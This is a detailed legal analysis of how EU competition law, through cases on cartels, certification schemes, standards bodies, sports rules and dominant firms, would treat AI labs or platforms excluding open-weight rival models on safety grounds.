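The European Commission considers a standard so harmful by nature that an authority doesn't need to prove its effects when the standard is part of a broader agreement to exclude actual or potential competitors. In one of its two examples, a country's manufacturers adopt a standard through their trade association, which then presses other companies not to sell products that don't comply. In the other, producers of an established product collude to keep a new technology out of an existing standard.

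In the first example, the pressure matters more than the text of the standard. The association could probably publish and recommend the same requirements if it let shops and customers decide whether to follow them. It goes too far when it tries to stop them from choosing something else.

The second example is a cartel among makers of district heating pipes, which carry hot water underground from a central plant to homes. *Commission Decision of 21 October 1998* (1998) describes how the cartel began in Denmark in about November 1990 and covered nearly the whole European Community by 1994. The producers divided up markets, fixed prices and decided in advance who would win each contract. They also used quality standards to keep prices up and delay cheaper technology.

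The cheaper technology made pipes in one continuous process, whereas producers had traditionally filled them with foam one by one. Løgstør, the second-largest producer, switched first and said its costs fell by 15% to 20%, partly because the new pipes needed less foam and a thinner outer jacket. Although Løgstør belonged to the cartel too, its competitors replied that the new pipes didn't meet the norms and insisted on the old requirements for jacket thickness and foam density. Rules of this kind specify how to build a pipe, so a cheaper design can fail them even if it keeps the water just as hot.

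The cartel also acted against Powerpipe, the only substantial producer outside it, which had about 2% of the West European market. Powerpipe complained that the other producers had lured away its key managers and interfered with its contracts. Powerpipe never belonged to the industry's trade association, which ABB, the market leader, had effectively controlled since it was founded in 1991. The association's official purpose was to ensure quality, and it issued its own technical standards.

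The European Commission fined the producers. They had fixed prices and shared out markets, so it would surely have fined them even if they had played no part in the norms. The case confirms that quality rules can be part of a cartel, but it is much less useful for judging a committee that rejects a new product for reasons engineers could reasonably debate.

Companies can also break Article 101 by coordinating what they tell others about safety. Roche sold Avastin, a cancer drug, and Novartis sold Lucentis, an eye drug. Genentech, part of the Roche group, had developed both. Doctors found they could treat eye patients with small doses of Avastin, which cost far less than Lucentis, although regulators had not approved it for that use. Roche had little reason to welcome this because it earned royalties on Lucentis. In 2014 the Italian competition authority fined the two companies about €180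 million in total for agreeing to exaggerate the risks of using Avastin in the eye.

An Italian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to apply Article 101 to these facts. In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (case C-179/16), decided in January 2018, the Court held that such an agreement restricts competition by object if the companies gave regulators, doctors or the public misleading information, amid scientific uncertainty, to reduce the competition one product faced from the other. The Court noted that the company authorised to sell the drug had the duty to report side effects, so an agreement with the seller of a rival product was hard to explain as ordinary safety work. It left the Italian court to decide whether the information was misleading, and in 2019 Italy's highest administrative court upheld the fines.

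*Hoffmann-La Roche* is the closest of these cases to the common accusation that the leading AI labs exaggerate danger for commercial reasons, although the case was not about a standard. The ruling applies only when companies agree to spread misleading information, so it does not cover a company that publishes its own honest tests of a rival's product. Uncertainty about the risk was no defence, so two companies that know the evidence is mixed can still break the law by agreeing to present it as settled.

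### Restriction by effect

Most disputed standards are not part of a plan to exclude competitors, or at least nobody can prove such a plan. An authority then has to examine the standard's actual or likely effects on competition. The European Commission considers the following factors in light of how the particular market works.

| Factor | Raises concern | Reduces concern |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Companies can hardly sell without meeting the standard | Several voluntary standards compete |
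| Freedom to depart from the standard | Members may make only products that comply | Members may also make other products or write another standard |
| Access | Outsiders can't get the specification, or get it on worse terms | Anyone can get it on fair terms |
| Participation | Some competitors have no influence on the text | All competitors can take part, or the drafters at least consult them |
| Market share | Products that follow the standard dominate the market | Few companies use it |
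| Discrimination | The rules clearly disadvantage one kind of company | The same objective criteria apply to everyone |

The first test is market power, because the Commission considers that a standard without it cannot restrict competition. If a university group publishes a strict safety standard that nobody adopts, the standard does not harm competition, however unfair its requirements.

When a standard is new, nobody knows how many companies will adopt it, so the Commission may look at the combined market share of the companies that wrote it. But a high share doesn't prove that the standard harms competition. The Commission accepts that many standards are useful only if most of the industry follows them.

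In a case about early video recorders, companies that used Philips's VCR system had to make and sell only cassettes and recorders that followed its standard, and could not switch to another system. The Commission objected that this went further than necessary, since cassettes would have worked in every company's machines if the companies had only promised to follow the standard whenever they made VCR equipment. The ban on other systems may have kept better ones off the market, and Philips's strong position made this more serious.

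By contrast, the Commission would probably allow large electronics companies to develop a successor to the DVD together, as long as anyone could take part and the companies could still make rival products. If they agreed not to make rival products, the project would probably restrict competition.

The Commission is more flexible about who takes part in setting a standard. It generally expects companies to let all competitors take part, and this matters more the more influential the standard is likely to be. A smaller group may still be acceptable if other standards compete with its own, if a larger group would probably never have agreed, or if the limit is temporary and everyone gets a say at the main stages. Informing and consulting outsiders can also reduce the harm from excluding them.

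X/Open shows how a closed group can restrict competition even if it publishes its results. X/Open's *X-Open To Help Unix International With CAE Conformance* describes the group, founded in 1984, as a non-profit consortium of computer companies. Its members wanted software written for one company's Unix machines to run on the others', which would make it easier for customers to change supplier. They decided by simple majority whom to admit.

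The European Commission found that the X/Open agreement restricted competition, even though nobody accused X/Open of keeping the finished standard secret. Its reasons were that outsiders could not influence the standard and missed the technical understanding that members gained by working on it. Members could also start building products to the standard before it was adopted, while everyone else had to wait. A company whose safety policy becomes the basis of an AI standard would have a similar head start.

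The X/Open agreement restricted competition, but the Commission granted it an exemption from December 1986 until November 1990. It did so partly because the group's results were useful and the group was willing to publish them as quickly as possible. The Commission also accepted that a group open to every willing company would have been hard to manage.

### The Dutch crane certificate

A dispute about crane hire is the best precedent for a private safety certificate that shuts out competitors. A mobile crane can work only within about 50 kilometres of its base, and customers often book at short notice, so Dutch hire firms regularly rented cranes from each other. Many belonged to a trade association, FNK, which initiated the creation of a certification body, SCK, in the mid-1980s. SCK checked firms' finances, staff and cranes for a fee. From January 1991, it prohibited certified firms from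 renting cranes from uncertified ones.

A year later, a hire firm called Van Marwijk and ten others complained. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 29 November 1995* (1995) describes the barriers outsiders had faced. Until September 1987, SCK certified only FNK members, and FNK admitted only firms established in the Netherlands. After that, non-members could apply, but until 1992 they paid roughly three times as much as members. Until May 1993, applicants also had to be on the Dutch commercial register, which was an obstacle for foreign firms. FNK at first chose SCK's whole board, and later had the final say over half of it.

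The certificate mattered more because Shell and the Dutch railways had internal instructions to use only certified firms. Shell was also represented on the committee that wrote the requirements. An uncertified firm could lose work from these large customers and from certified competitors, which were no longer allowed to rent its cranes. SCK could also suspend a firm that broke the rules and advertise the suspension in the trade press.

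The Commission accepted that such a ban might not restrict competition if the certification system was completely open, independent and transparent, and recognised equivalent guarantees from elsewhere. SCK's system was not completely open and did not recognise equivalent guarantees. SCK and FNK challenged the decision, but the Court of First Instance upheld it on the ban in *Stichting Certificatie Kraanverhuurbedrijf (SCK) and Federatie van Nederlandse Kraanbedrijven (FNK) v Commission* (1997).

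The judges' reasoning about equivalent guarantees is the part most likely to matter for AI. If an uncertified firm can prove in another way that its cranes are just as safe, refusing to deal with it only protects certified firms from competition and does not improve quality. In 1993 SCK offered to recognise certificates from other private bodies with equivalent criteria, but the offer was of little use because no such bodies existed in the Netherlands or its neighbours. Cranes that had passed only the official government inspection would still not have qualified.

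SCK's best argument was that its certification system could not work without the ban, because customers who hired a certified firm expected certified quality and would not get it if the firm used an uncertified firm's crane. The Dutch body that had accredited SCK also required it to ensure that subcontractors met the conditions. The European Commission replied that the accreditation rules offered several ways to do this, including letting the main contractor check the subcontractor's papers. The system also kept working after SCK suspended the ban in November 1993.

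The Court of First Instance went further, holding that the ban could not be justified even if it was necessary to keep the system coherent, because the closed system was itself incompatible with the rule against restrictive agreements. SCK had also met the relevant European norms for certification bodies, but this did not help its case, because those norms cover good certification practice, not compliance with competition law.

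According to the minutes of a regional FNK meeting in 1983, one member called a certification institute "a very healthy thing" that should have an effect on prices. The judges cited this unusually frank evidence of purpose against SCK's claim that certification had made competition more intense. SCK would have lost even without it, because its system was closed and covered a large part of the market. Estimates of the market share held by SCK and FNK firms ranged from 37% to 78%, and the judges considered even the lowest large enough.

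Nobody measured how much business the uncertified firms had lost. The Commission inferred from the size of SCK's membership, the frequency of subcontracting and the role of the big customers that the uncertified firms' turnover had probably fallen significantly. An economist would want much more evidence before concluding that a standard had harmed competition. A critic of an AI standard might therefore win in court with evidence that would look weak in an academic paper.

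Small companies might still find the process too slow. The complaint reached the Commission in January 1992, and the final judgment came in October 1997. National courts can apply Article 101 themselves, and a Dutch court suspended the ban within a month of the complaint, but an appeal court allowed SCK to bring it back for more than a year. The Commission fined SCK ECU 300,000 for the ban (the ECU was the forerunner of the euro), and the judges cut this to ECU 100,000 because the original fine was larger than SCK's yearly turnover. The Commission also fined FNK ECU 11.5 million for a separate scheme to keep prices up.

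### Opening up ship classification

Before a ship goes to sea, a classification society checks its design and construction against technical rules, and inspects the ship regularly afterwards. The largest societies belong to an international association, IACS, which sets common minimum requirements. In 2009 the Commission was concerned that IACS might be keeping other societies out of its membership and technical work, and denying them access to its documents. IACS avoided a fine by promising changes, without admitting that it had broken the law, and the Commission accepted those promises that October.

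IACS's *Commitments Offered to the European Commission* covered four problems:

- Membership: IACS would admit any society that met published criteria, give written reasons for refusing one, and set up an independent board to hear appeals. It would also check regularly that existing members still met the criteria.
- Working groups: a society outside IACS could join the discussion of any new technical item, with the same information and the same chance to speak as members. It would pay its own costs and a fair share of the group's.
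- Audit: independent certification bodies would take over from IACS's own auditors by 2011 at the latest, and they could also certify societies that were not members.
- Free access: IACS would publish its technical requirements and the background documents when members received them, and anyone could build them into their own rules without paying.

Even with these promises, a member of IACS still needed its own complete set of rules, enough surveyors around the world, long experience with new ships and staff who could contribute to the technical work. A small society might never qualify. The European Commission thought this was a suitable balance, because lower requirements could have reduced the quality of IACS's work. Membership also mattered less once outsiders could join the working groups, use the results and have an independent auditor confirm that they complied.

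Outsiders could speak in the working groups, but only members could adopt the requirements. New members that had not yet contributed to the technical work could not vote for their first three years. The Commission evidently thought a real chance to be heard was enough, at least when outsiders also had free access to the result and someone independent to complain to.

The IACS case would be a useful model for labs that wanted to open up a private standards body without admitting everyone. It is weaker as a precedent, because IACS and the Commission settled before anyone decided whether the old arrangements were illegal.

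### The cement standard that survived

EMC Development, a Swedish company, had a method for making what it called energetically modified cement. Europe's established producers mostly made Portland cement, the ordinary kind. In April 2000 the European standards body CEN adopted a cement standard, EN 197-1, at the request of the Commission and the European Free Trade Association. Cement that met it could carry the CE mark, which shows compliance with EU requirements. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Report* (2010) explains that the standard strongly favoured products with a high proportion of Portland cement, which suited the established producers better than EMC.

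EMC complained that these producers had formed a cartel and used CEN and their trade association, Cembureau, to create a barrier to entry. The Commission rejected the complaint in 2005. EMC lost in the General Court in 2010 and on appeal in the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2011 (*EMC Development AB v European Commission*).

EMC failed first on procedure, because it could not show that the Commission was clearly wrong to conclude that CEN had adopted the standard in an open, non-discriminatory and transparent way. It also could not prove that Cembureau and the chairman of CEN's cement committee had worked together to fit the standard to Portland cement. EMC argued that cartels operate in secret and that the judges should have given more weight to the details it had deduced. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that EMC had not specified which details it meant.

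EMC's second difficulty was that the standard was voluntary. EMC argued that builders had to follow it in practice, but the General Court found no evidence that the market had changed when CEN adopted it. If customers preferred Portland cement before the standard existed, their preference afterwards doesn't show that the standard shut anyone out. This test is hard for a newcomer to meet, because it may have no earlier sales to compare against.

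EMC also argued that because every standard organises the market artificially, the law should presume that standards restrict competition and make the other side prove otherwise. The Court held that no rule of EU law creates such a presumption against harmonised standards. Anyone who challenges one of the new European standards for AI will therefore have to prove that it restricts competition.

The ruling was only a weak endorsement of the cement standard. The judges checked whether the Commission had made an obvious mistake in rejecting EMC's complaint, which it had no duty to investigate in full, and did not decide for themselves whether the standard was fair. They also refused to examine whether the standard broke the EU's law on construction products, under which standards were meant to describe performance where practicable. EMC raised some of its most interesting points too late for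 the General Court to consider them, including the role of informal groups within the committee and the fact that EMC had not been invited to contribute.

### Why the crane firms lost and the cement producers didn't

Both the crane certificate and the cement standard were formally voluntary. A hire firm could operate without SCK's certificate, and a company could sell cement that did not meet EN 197-1. But certified crane firms were not allowed to deal with uncertified ones, whereas nobody proved that cement producers had made a similar agreement.

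EMC alleged that the producers controlled between 30% and 70% of the makers of concrete and aggregates, and had threatened to cut off supplies to any that bought EMC's cement. If EMC had proved that the producers made this threat jointly, the case would have closely resembled the Commission's example of an association putting pressure on third parties, and the standard's neutral procedure would probably not have protected the producers.

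The alternatives open to outsiders also differed. SCK refused to accept an official inspection as proof that a crane was safe. The construction law allowed a cement that differed significantly from the standard to earn the CE mark through a separate technical approval. Such a route may be slow and expensive, but its existence makes it harder to argue that a standard has closed the market. The EU's AI Act similarly lets a developer show compliance without following a harmonised standard or signing the Code of Practice.

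The two texts also came from different kinds of bodies. The Dutch trade association had created SCK and influenced its board for years, whereas 19 national standards bodies adopted the cement standard. Industry experts can still dominate the drafting in such a system, as critics of Europe's AI committee complain. EMC's defeat suggests that complaints about who took part in the drafting will achieve little without evidence of what they agreed to do.

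The Commission's view also carried a lot of weight in both disputes. It had found against SCK and for the cement producers, and both times the judges would overturn its economic judgments only if it had clearly made a mistake. A small company that can't persuade the Commission will find it hard to get the decision overturned in court, but it can still sue its competitors in a national court.

Later judgments may have weakened the argument that harmonised standards are voluntary. *Is it really all about the money* cites the 2012 *Fra.bo* ruling for the view that such standards are mandatory in practice, because the presumption of compliance is so strong that other ways of showing compliance are hardly usable. *Fra.bo* was about the free movement of goods, so it did not overturn the cement ruling. But it gives a future challenger a better reply to the claim that anyone is free to ignore the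 standard, especially if the challenger can show, as the crane firms could, that large customers insist on the standard.

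## Can safety justify excluding a competitor under EU law?

EU law sometimes lets companies exclude a competitor for safety reasons, but the companies must prove that one of two justifications applies. The first is Article 101(3) of the Treaty, which exempts agreements whose benefits meet four conditions. The second is an exception that the EU's judges created for rules that serve the public interest. A rule that qualifies doesn't break Article 101 in the first place.

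| | Article 101(3) | The judges' exception |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions by effect | Can qualify | Can qualify |
| Restrictions by object | Can qualify, but rarely do | Cannot qualify |
| Whose safety counts | Mainly that of customers | The public's |
| What companies must show | Benefits that at least make up for the harm to customers | A legitimate aim, and no less restrictive way to achieve it as well |

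### The four conditions applied to safety

An agreement has to meet all four conditions of Article 101(3) to be exempt. The Commission used to grant exemptions itself, as it did for X/Open. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and defend that judgement if someone challenges it.

The first condition is that the agreement brings efficiency gains. These include better products as well as lower costs, and the European Commission accepts that safety standards can raise quality and help customers choose. But the Commission wants gains that outsiders can verify. Companies that claim to reduce water pollution, for example, must explain exactly how their agreement does so and estimate by how much. Labs would have to name a danger, show how their standard reduces it and estimate the reduction. They could probably do this for a filter that blocks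 a known kind of attack, but it would be much harder for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Each restriction must also be indispensable, meaning that the companies have no practicable way to achieve the same gain with less harm to competition. The Commission considers that making a standard binding on a whole industry is "in principle" not indispensable. Its general reasoning suggests this is because companies should normally decide for themselves how to improve their products, since customers who value an improvement will pay for it. On that reasoning, a certified model can compete with an uncertified one, so there is no need to ban the uncertified one.

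This reasoning works less well when the danger threatens people other than the model's user. A criminal won't choose a model because it has a safety certificate, and the hospital they attack has no say. The Commission recognises a similar problem with pollution. In one of its examples, all washing machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models within two years. These models account for about 35% of sales, and the average person who would have bought one will pay at least €40 to €70 more.

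The Commission would probably exempt that agreement because advertising campaigns had already failed to change what people bought, and the average buyer would recover the extra cost within one to two years through lower bills. If only two producers out of ten had joined, customers could have bought the polluting machines from the other eight.

The example shows that a binding safety standard is possible, but the washing-machine agreement didn't exclude anyone, because every producer already made some of the efficient models. A ban on publishing weights could leave some developers without a business, so a court would probably look harder for a milder alternative, such as a short delay before release.

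Companies also can't justify a restriction by saying that it helps them obey the law, because the law already requires each company to comply on its own. They can, however, agree on a substantially higher standard than the law requires, or on a faster or cheaper way to comply if the law leaves room for that. Labs that agreed only to carry out the AI Act's risk assessments would therefore struggle to show that they needed to exclude anyone.

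The agreement must also not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. This condition gives open-weight developers limited protection. The Commission accepts that competition can survive the loss of one variant of a product, and even an industry-wide agreement can pass if the companies still compete hard on something important, such as price. If a court saw open-weight models as one variant among many, it might find that the leading labs still competed enough. The agreement would be harder to defend if nearly everyone used the companies' standard and outsiders had no effective access to it.

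### Does the safety of strangers count?

The remaining condition is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. "Consumers" here means the companies' direct and indirect customers, not the public, and they must end up no worse off overall. This is awkward for AI safety because many possible victims of an attack have never bought anything from an AI company.

The Commission's guidelines on sustainability agreements offer a partial answer. Customers can benefit directly from a better product, or indirectly if they would willingly pay more to protect other people. They can also benefit as members of the public, which counts if the customers largely overlap with the wider group that benefits. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel, for example, also breathe cleaner air. But Europeans who buy sustainable cotton shirts don't live where the cotton grows, so cleaner water there counts only if they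 would pay extra for it.

The calculation is roughly:

benefit that counts = direct benefit to customers + what they would pay to protect others + their share of the harm avoided

Suppose a standard prevents €500 million of damage from cyberattacks each year but costs customers €150 million in higher prices (all numbers here are invented). If customers would have suffered 20% of the damage, only €100 million counts. The agreement then fails this condition unless the other two terms make up the difference, even though the total damage prevented is more than three times the cost to customers. If customers would have suffered 60%, €300 million counts and the agreement passes. A safety standard should therefore become easier to justify as more people use AI or buy products that contain it.

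The Commission particularly values evidence from public authorities and recognised academic organisations, so tests by a body such as Britain's AISI could help. If nobody can quantify the benefit, other evidence may be enough, as long as it shows a clear and more than marginal benefit to customers. The Commission admits it has little experience of measuring such benefits.

It is also uncertain whether a court would extend this reasoning to AI. The legal scholar Margherita Colangelo, in *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements*, lists sustainability aims such as lower greenhouse gas emissions, resilient infrastructure and animal welfare. AI safety is not among her examples, though protection from cyberattacks could arguably fall under resilient infrastructure. The same four conditions apply to every agreement, so it would be odd to count cleaner air as a benefit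 but not fewer such attacks on hospitals. Colangelo also notes that some scholars doubt that private companies can be relied on to coordinate in the public interest.

### The exception for rules in the public interest

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) created the second defence in *Wouters* (C-309/99, 2002). The Dutch bar had banned lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that this restricted competition, but held that the bar could reasonably consider the ban necessary for the proper practice of law, including lawyers' independence and duty of secrecy. In *Meca-Medina* (C-519/04 P, 2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged the anti-doping rules that had led to their suspension. They lost because the rules helped keep sport fair, and they had not shown that the limit for the banned steroid was too strict.

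The CJEU's *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* (2026) restates the test. In practice, a court checks the following:

1. The rule pursues a legitimate aim in the public interest that is not itself anti-competitive.
2. The rule is suitable for achieving that aim.
3. No other measure would work as well while restricting competition less.
4. The harm to competition is not out of proportion to the aim. In particular, the rule must not eliminate all competition.

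This test suits AI safety better than Article 101(3) does, because the companies don't have to show that their own customers are no worse off. Preventing a pandemic would surely be a legitimate aim, whether or not the people protected were customers.

But a legitimate aim isn't enough, as the Court showed in *API* (C-184/13, 2014). Italy defended minimum costs for road haulage, set by a body made up mainly of industry representatives, as a way to protect road safety. The Court agreed that road safety was a legitimate aim but found no adequate link between the minimum costs and safer roads. Existing rules, such as those on drivers' working hours, could protect safety with less harm to competition. A safety standard that requires models to run only on the developer's servers would face a similar objection if testing models or filtering their training data could reduce the danger as much.

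It is unclear how far ordinary companies can use this exception. The German court that referred the *ROGON* dispute pointed out that earlier cases had concerned professional bodies and sport. The test itself mentions neither, and the European Commission acknowledges the exception in its guidelines on sustainability agreements, which ordinary companies make. Still, judges may trust three AI labs to regulate their rivals less than they trust a bar association to regulate lawyers.

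### The limit set in December 2023

On 21 December 2023, the CJEU ruled in three sports cases that the exception does not cover restrictions by object. *European Superleague* concerned FIFA and UEFA's power to approve new football competitions, *International Skating Union* concerned penalties for skaters who entered unauthorised events, and *Royal Antwerp* concerned quotas for home-grown footballers. In a later case the Court explained that restrictions by object are too harmful to count as justified and proportionate. They can be exempted only under Article 101(3).

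The limit matters most when labs go beyond writing a standard. If labs agreed to press cloud companies to drop every uncertified model, a court would probably find a restriction by object. The labs could not then rely on the public interest exception, however dangerous some of those models were.

Labs might reply that they were trying to protect people, not restrict competition. The CJEU's *LPFP v Autoridade da Concorrência* (2026) suggests this argument would rarely work. When Covid-19 interrupted the 2019–20 season, Portuguese football clubs agreed not to hire players who had ended their contracts because of the pandemic. The Court said such an agreement normally restricts competition by object, but the national court could decide otherwise after looking closely at the circumstances. One reason for allowing this possibility was that stable squads helped keep the championship fair, which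 was good for competition between the clubs.

The Court contrasted this with aims that are legitimate but neutral for competition. Protecting the public from cyberattacks seems to be such an aim, so it probably wouldn't prevent a boycott from being a restriction by object. The Court also said that even a pandemic doesn't by itself justify an exception to Article 101, so labs are unlikely to succeed by pleading urgency alone.

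Other parts of the 2026 rulings favour standard-setters. In the Portuguese case, the Court held that the exception can cover an agreement that companies make in collaboration with their association, rejecting the Commission's view that it covers only an association's formal rules. *ROGON* concerned the German football federation's rules on players' agents, who are not members. The Court held that the exception can apply even when rules affect non-members. An association of AI companies could therefore try to justify a rule that its members may buy only from suppliers that pass certain tests.

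Under the same judgment, a court should separately assess any set of provisions that has its own aim or effect, unless splitting them up would be artificial. If a standard combined incident reporting with a ban on open weights, the value of the reports would not justify the ban.

### When a competitor gives the permission

The rules are stricter for a body that both competes in a market and decides who else may enter it. In *MOTOE* (C-49/07, 2008), Greek law gave an automobile club that organised motorcycle races a say in whether others could hold them. The CJEU held that a state could not give a competitor this power without limits, obligations and review. In *OTOC* (C-1/12, 2013), the Portuguese accountants' association required its members to take training, reserved the right to provide part of it and decided which other providers could offer the rest. The Court found that this restricted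 competition and went further than necessary to ensure good accountancy.

*European Superleague* applied the same principle to FIFA and UEFA, which ran their own tournaments and could block rival ones. Such a body needs criteria and procedures that are transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate, and an independent court must be able to review its decisions. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *The CJEU's Next Wave on Sports and Competition* (2026), approval rules without transparent and non-discriminatory criteria may be both a restriction by object and an abuse of dominance. A body without such criteria could therefore lose the public interest defence before a court considered whether its concerns were real.

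If the criteria for an AI safety certificate were transparent, a developer could read the pass mark before paying for the test. Objective criteria would rely on measured results, not on whether the developer seemed trustworthy. To avoid discrimination, the certifying body would have to hold its founders' models to the same requirements as other developers' models. A proportionate test would be no stricter than the danger warranted, so a small translation model would not need the same checks as a model that can break into company networks. The Standards Authority that the three leading labs are planning would need such safeguards if developers came to need its certificate to sell a model.

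A licence requirement is not automatically suspect under EU competition law. FIFA requires football agents to hold a licence, and the CJEU considered its rules in *RRC Sports* (C-209/23) in July 2026. *The FIFA Football Agent Regulations under scrutiny by the Court of Justice*, by the law firm Withers, reports that the licence is not in itself a restriction by object. FIFA may also refuse people with certain criminal convictions or disciplinary sanctions if its criteria are transparent, objective and non-discriminatory.

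One FIFA rule fared much worse before the Court. It mostly barred agents from approaching a player who had an exclusive contract with another agent until the last two months of that contract, but the existing agent could renegotiate at any time. The CJEU's *The Court of Justice rules on whether FIFA's rules relating to agents* (2026) calls this an undue advantage for existing agents. FIFA argued that the rule clarified when agents could approach players, but Latham & Watkins report that the Court doubted such clarity was a legitimate public aim. An AI standard that required a long review for new developers but exempted established ones would be open to the same objection, unless the established developers' models had already passed an equivalent check.

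The right to review must be effective in practice. Sports bodies often force disputes into private arbitration. In August 2025 the Court ruled that national courts must be able to examine in depth whether the resulting decisions respect fundamental rules of EU law, according to Agence Europe's *National courts have power to review decisions of arbitral tribunals*. White & Case's *Three football cases before the CJEU* adds that in July 2026 the Court extended its demands for clear criteria and effective judicial control to disciplinary systems. An appeals panel chosen by the labs would therefore not be enough if it kept a rejected developer out of court.

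### Hilti's nails

*Hilti* (T-30/89, 1991) is the best-known case of a dominant company claiming to protect the public from a rival's product. Hilti made nail guns, the cartridges that powered them and the nails they fired. Two smaller companies, Eurofix and Bauco, made nails that fitted Hilti's guns. Hilti used several tactics to keep them out of the market, including tying sales of its cartridges to sales of its own nails. The Commission fined Hilti ECU 6 million for abusing its dominant position.

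Hilti replied that its rivals' nails were unsafe and that it had a duty to protect users. The judges noted that Hilti had never asked the British authorities to rule that the nails were dangerous. Hilti said that official action would have hurt its rivals more than its own conduct did, but the judges were not persuaded. Britain had laws against dangerous products and misleading claims, and authorities to enforce them. In those circumstances, the judges held, it was not a dominant company's role to eliminate products that "rightly or wrongly, it regards as dangerous". The Court of Justice dismissed Hilti's appeal in 1994.

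A leading lab that wanted to keep a rival's open model off the market could argue that *Hilti* applies only where an authority has safety rules for the product. Without such rules, the lab could say, only companies can deal with the danger. The European Commission accepts that companies may cooperate on problems that regulation doesn't fully address. The lab could add that published weights can't be recalled after a first accident, as a dangerous nail can.

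The rival could answer that the gap in the law makes no difference. The judges in *Hilti* worried about a company deciding whether its own competitors are safe, and that conflict of interest gets worse when no official can check the decision. Legislators may also have left a product unregulated on purpose. The Dutch crane-hire certifiers also claimed to be filling a gap, with checks that went beyond the legal requirements, but the Court of First Instance held that their closed system would restrict competition even if it added something to the law.

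In most cases, the excluded rival has the better argument. If no rule covers the danger, a company can try to show that it had to act, but it still needs good evidence that the danger is serious and must do no more than necessary. The gap in regulation is also smaller than it was a few years ago. The Commission can now enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so a lab that fears a rival's model can usually report its concerns there.

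The lab's argument is strongest when the danger is specific and waiting would make it irreversible. Suppose a large cloud company finds that a model due for public release next week gives accurate instructions for making a dangerous virus. The company could decline to host the weights for two weeks, send its evidence to the AI Office and let the developer respond. This would be much easier to defend than Hilti's conduct, because the company would be asking an authority to decide and would exclude the model only while waiting for an answer.

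## What if one dominant firm, or the state, imposes the standard?

A cloud company that decides on its own not to host a model has made no agreement with a competitor, so Article 101 doesn't apply. Article 102 does, if the company is dominant. If a legislature bars all cloud companies from hosting the model, a developer that loses its market will usually have to challenge the law, not its competitors.

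### Is any leading lab dominant?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) describe a dominant company as one that can behave largely independently of its competitors, its customers and, ultimately, consumers. A market share of 50% or more over a sustained period is normally enough evidence of dominance. Dominance is unlikely below 40%, but the Commission makes an exception where competitors face serious limits on their capacity. The exception could matter in AI, because customers might struggle to leave a lab with 35% of sales if its competitors had no spare computing power.

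The leading labs keep overtaking each other, so a customer who dislikes one lab's terms can usually go to another. The Commission also gives less weight to high shares of fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, because those shares may not last.

A complainant could get around this by defining the market narrowly. When the Commission fined the drug company AstraZeneca over its ulcer medicine Losec, it included only the newest class of ulcer drugs in the market. Wolters Kluwer's *Case C-457/10 P, AstraZeneca v Commission, Judgment of 6 December 2012* criticizes this approach for making it easy to find that companies with expensive new products are dominant. No lab is likely to dominate the market for AI models in general, but one might dominate a narrower market for models that can find flaws in well-protected networks, at least until the others catch up.

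Market shares are also hard to measure when some models are free. A share based on sales leaves out free downloads, which makes the closed labs look stronger than they are. The Commission can count users or usage instead, but nobody knows how much people run open-weight models on their own machines.

The Commission consulted on a draft of its guidelines in 2024, and the final text does not bind the courts. The law firm Freshfields welcomes the Commission's retreat from suggesting that companies with very low market shares could be dominant. But it argues that the guidelines concentrate on the case law that helps the Commission intervene, so they are not a neutral summary.

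### Can the labs be dominant together?

Several companies can be dominant together if contracts, joint ventures, shared directors or shareholdings lead them to act as one on the market. The three leading labs have some such links. Google is a major investor in Anthropic, for example, and all three belong to the Frontier Model Forum. But links count only if they lead the companies to follow a common policy, and the labs took different sides on the July 2026 letter and the Massachusetts proposal. The Standards Authority they are planning would be better evidence of a common policy if they used it to decide together which models customers would accept.

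Companies can also be jointly dominant without any agreement, if each follows the same policy because breaking ranks would not pay. The European Commission looks for four things:

- a policy that all of them can easily settle on
- a way for each to see whether the others are following it
- a credible response to any company that doesn't
- no competitor or customer strong enough to spoil the result

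A policy of never publishing the best weights would meet the first two conditions, since it is simple and everyone would notice a breach. The third is doubtful, because the obvious way for other labs to respond to a breach would be to publish their own weights, which would be expensive. The fourth almost certainly fails while Moonshot and others publish models only a few months behind the leaders. The Commission acknowledges that enforcement against this kind of joint dominance has been rare.

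### Safety terms in a cloud or an app store

Article 102 is easier to apply to a company that controls a route to customers than to a lab. In 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, just below the level at which the Commission starts to expect dominance. App stores can be clearer cases. In 2024 the Commission found Apple dominant in distributing music-streaming apps to iPhone and iPad users.

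A dominant firm could exclude open models without mentioning them. A cloud provider might list only models whose developer can withdraw every copy, which no open-weight developer can promise. An app store might require AI apps to send each query to a service that keeps a log, which would rule out an app that runs a small model on the phone itself.

Whether this is an abuse depends partly on why the company built the catalogue or store. If a dominant company built one solely for its own use, it can normally refuse to share it. To challenge the refusal, a competitor would have to show that it could not do without access and that the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from that competitor. These conditions are hard to meet, and a developer that could use another cloud, even a worse one, would normally fail the first.

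If the dominant company built its platform for others to use, as with a cloud catalogue or an app store, the excluded company doesn't have to show that access is indispensable. The Court of Justice decided this in *Android Auto* (C-233/23, 2025), after Google had refused to make an app for finding electric-car chargers work with its system for car screens. The excluded company still has to show that the refusal departs from normal competition and is capable of excluding competitors.

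When a dominant company refuses a rival, evidence that it favours its own products can help show that the refusal departs from normal competition. Several cloud companies develop models or have invested in labs that do. If one of them required outside testing of every open model but waived it for its own, its safety reason would look weak. Unclear terms and slow replies to applicants can also count against a dominant company. In December 2025 the Commission began investigating Meta's terms for WhatsApp, which barred other companies from using its business tools to offer general-purpose chatbots. Meta cited strain on its systems, not safety, but the investigation shows that authorities will examine a platform's reasons for excluding rival AI.

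A dominant company can defend its terms as necessary for safety, but it has to prove that they are. The European Commission wants a public interest aim to be "genuine and objectively defined", and accepts that legislation, official guidance or an impartial standards process can define it. A cloud company that applied the EU's Code of Practice evenly would therefore be in a better position than one that invented its own rules. But the Commission also concludes from *Hilti*, the nail-gun case, that dominant companies are not generally responsible for making others obey the law. A cloud company that excluded every developer who hadn't signed a voluntary code would be requiring more than the law does.

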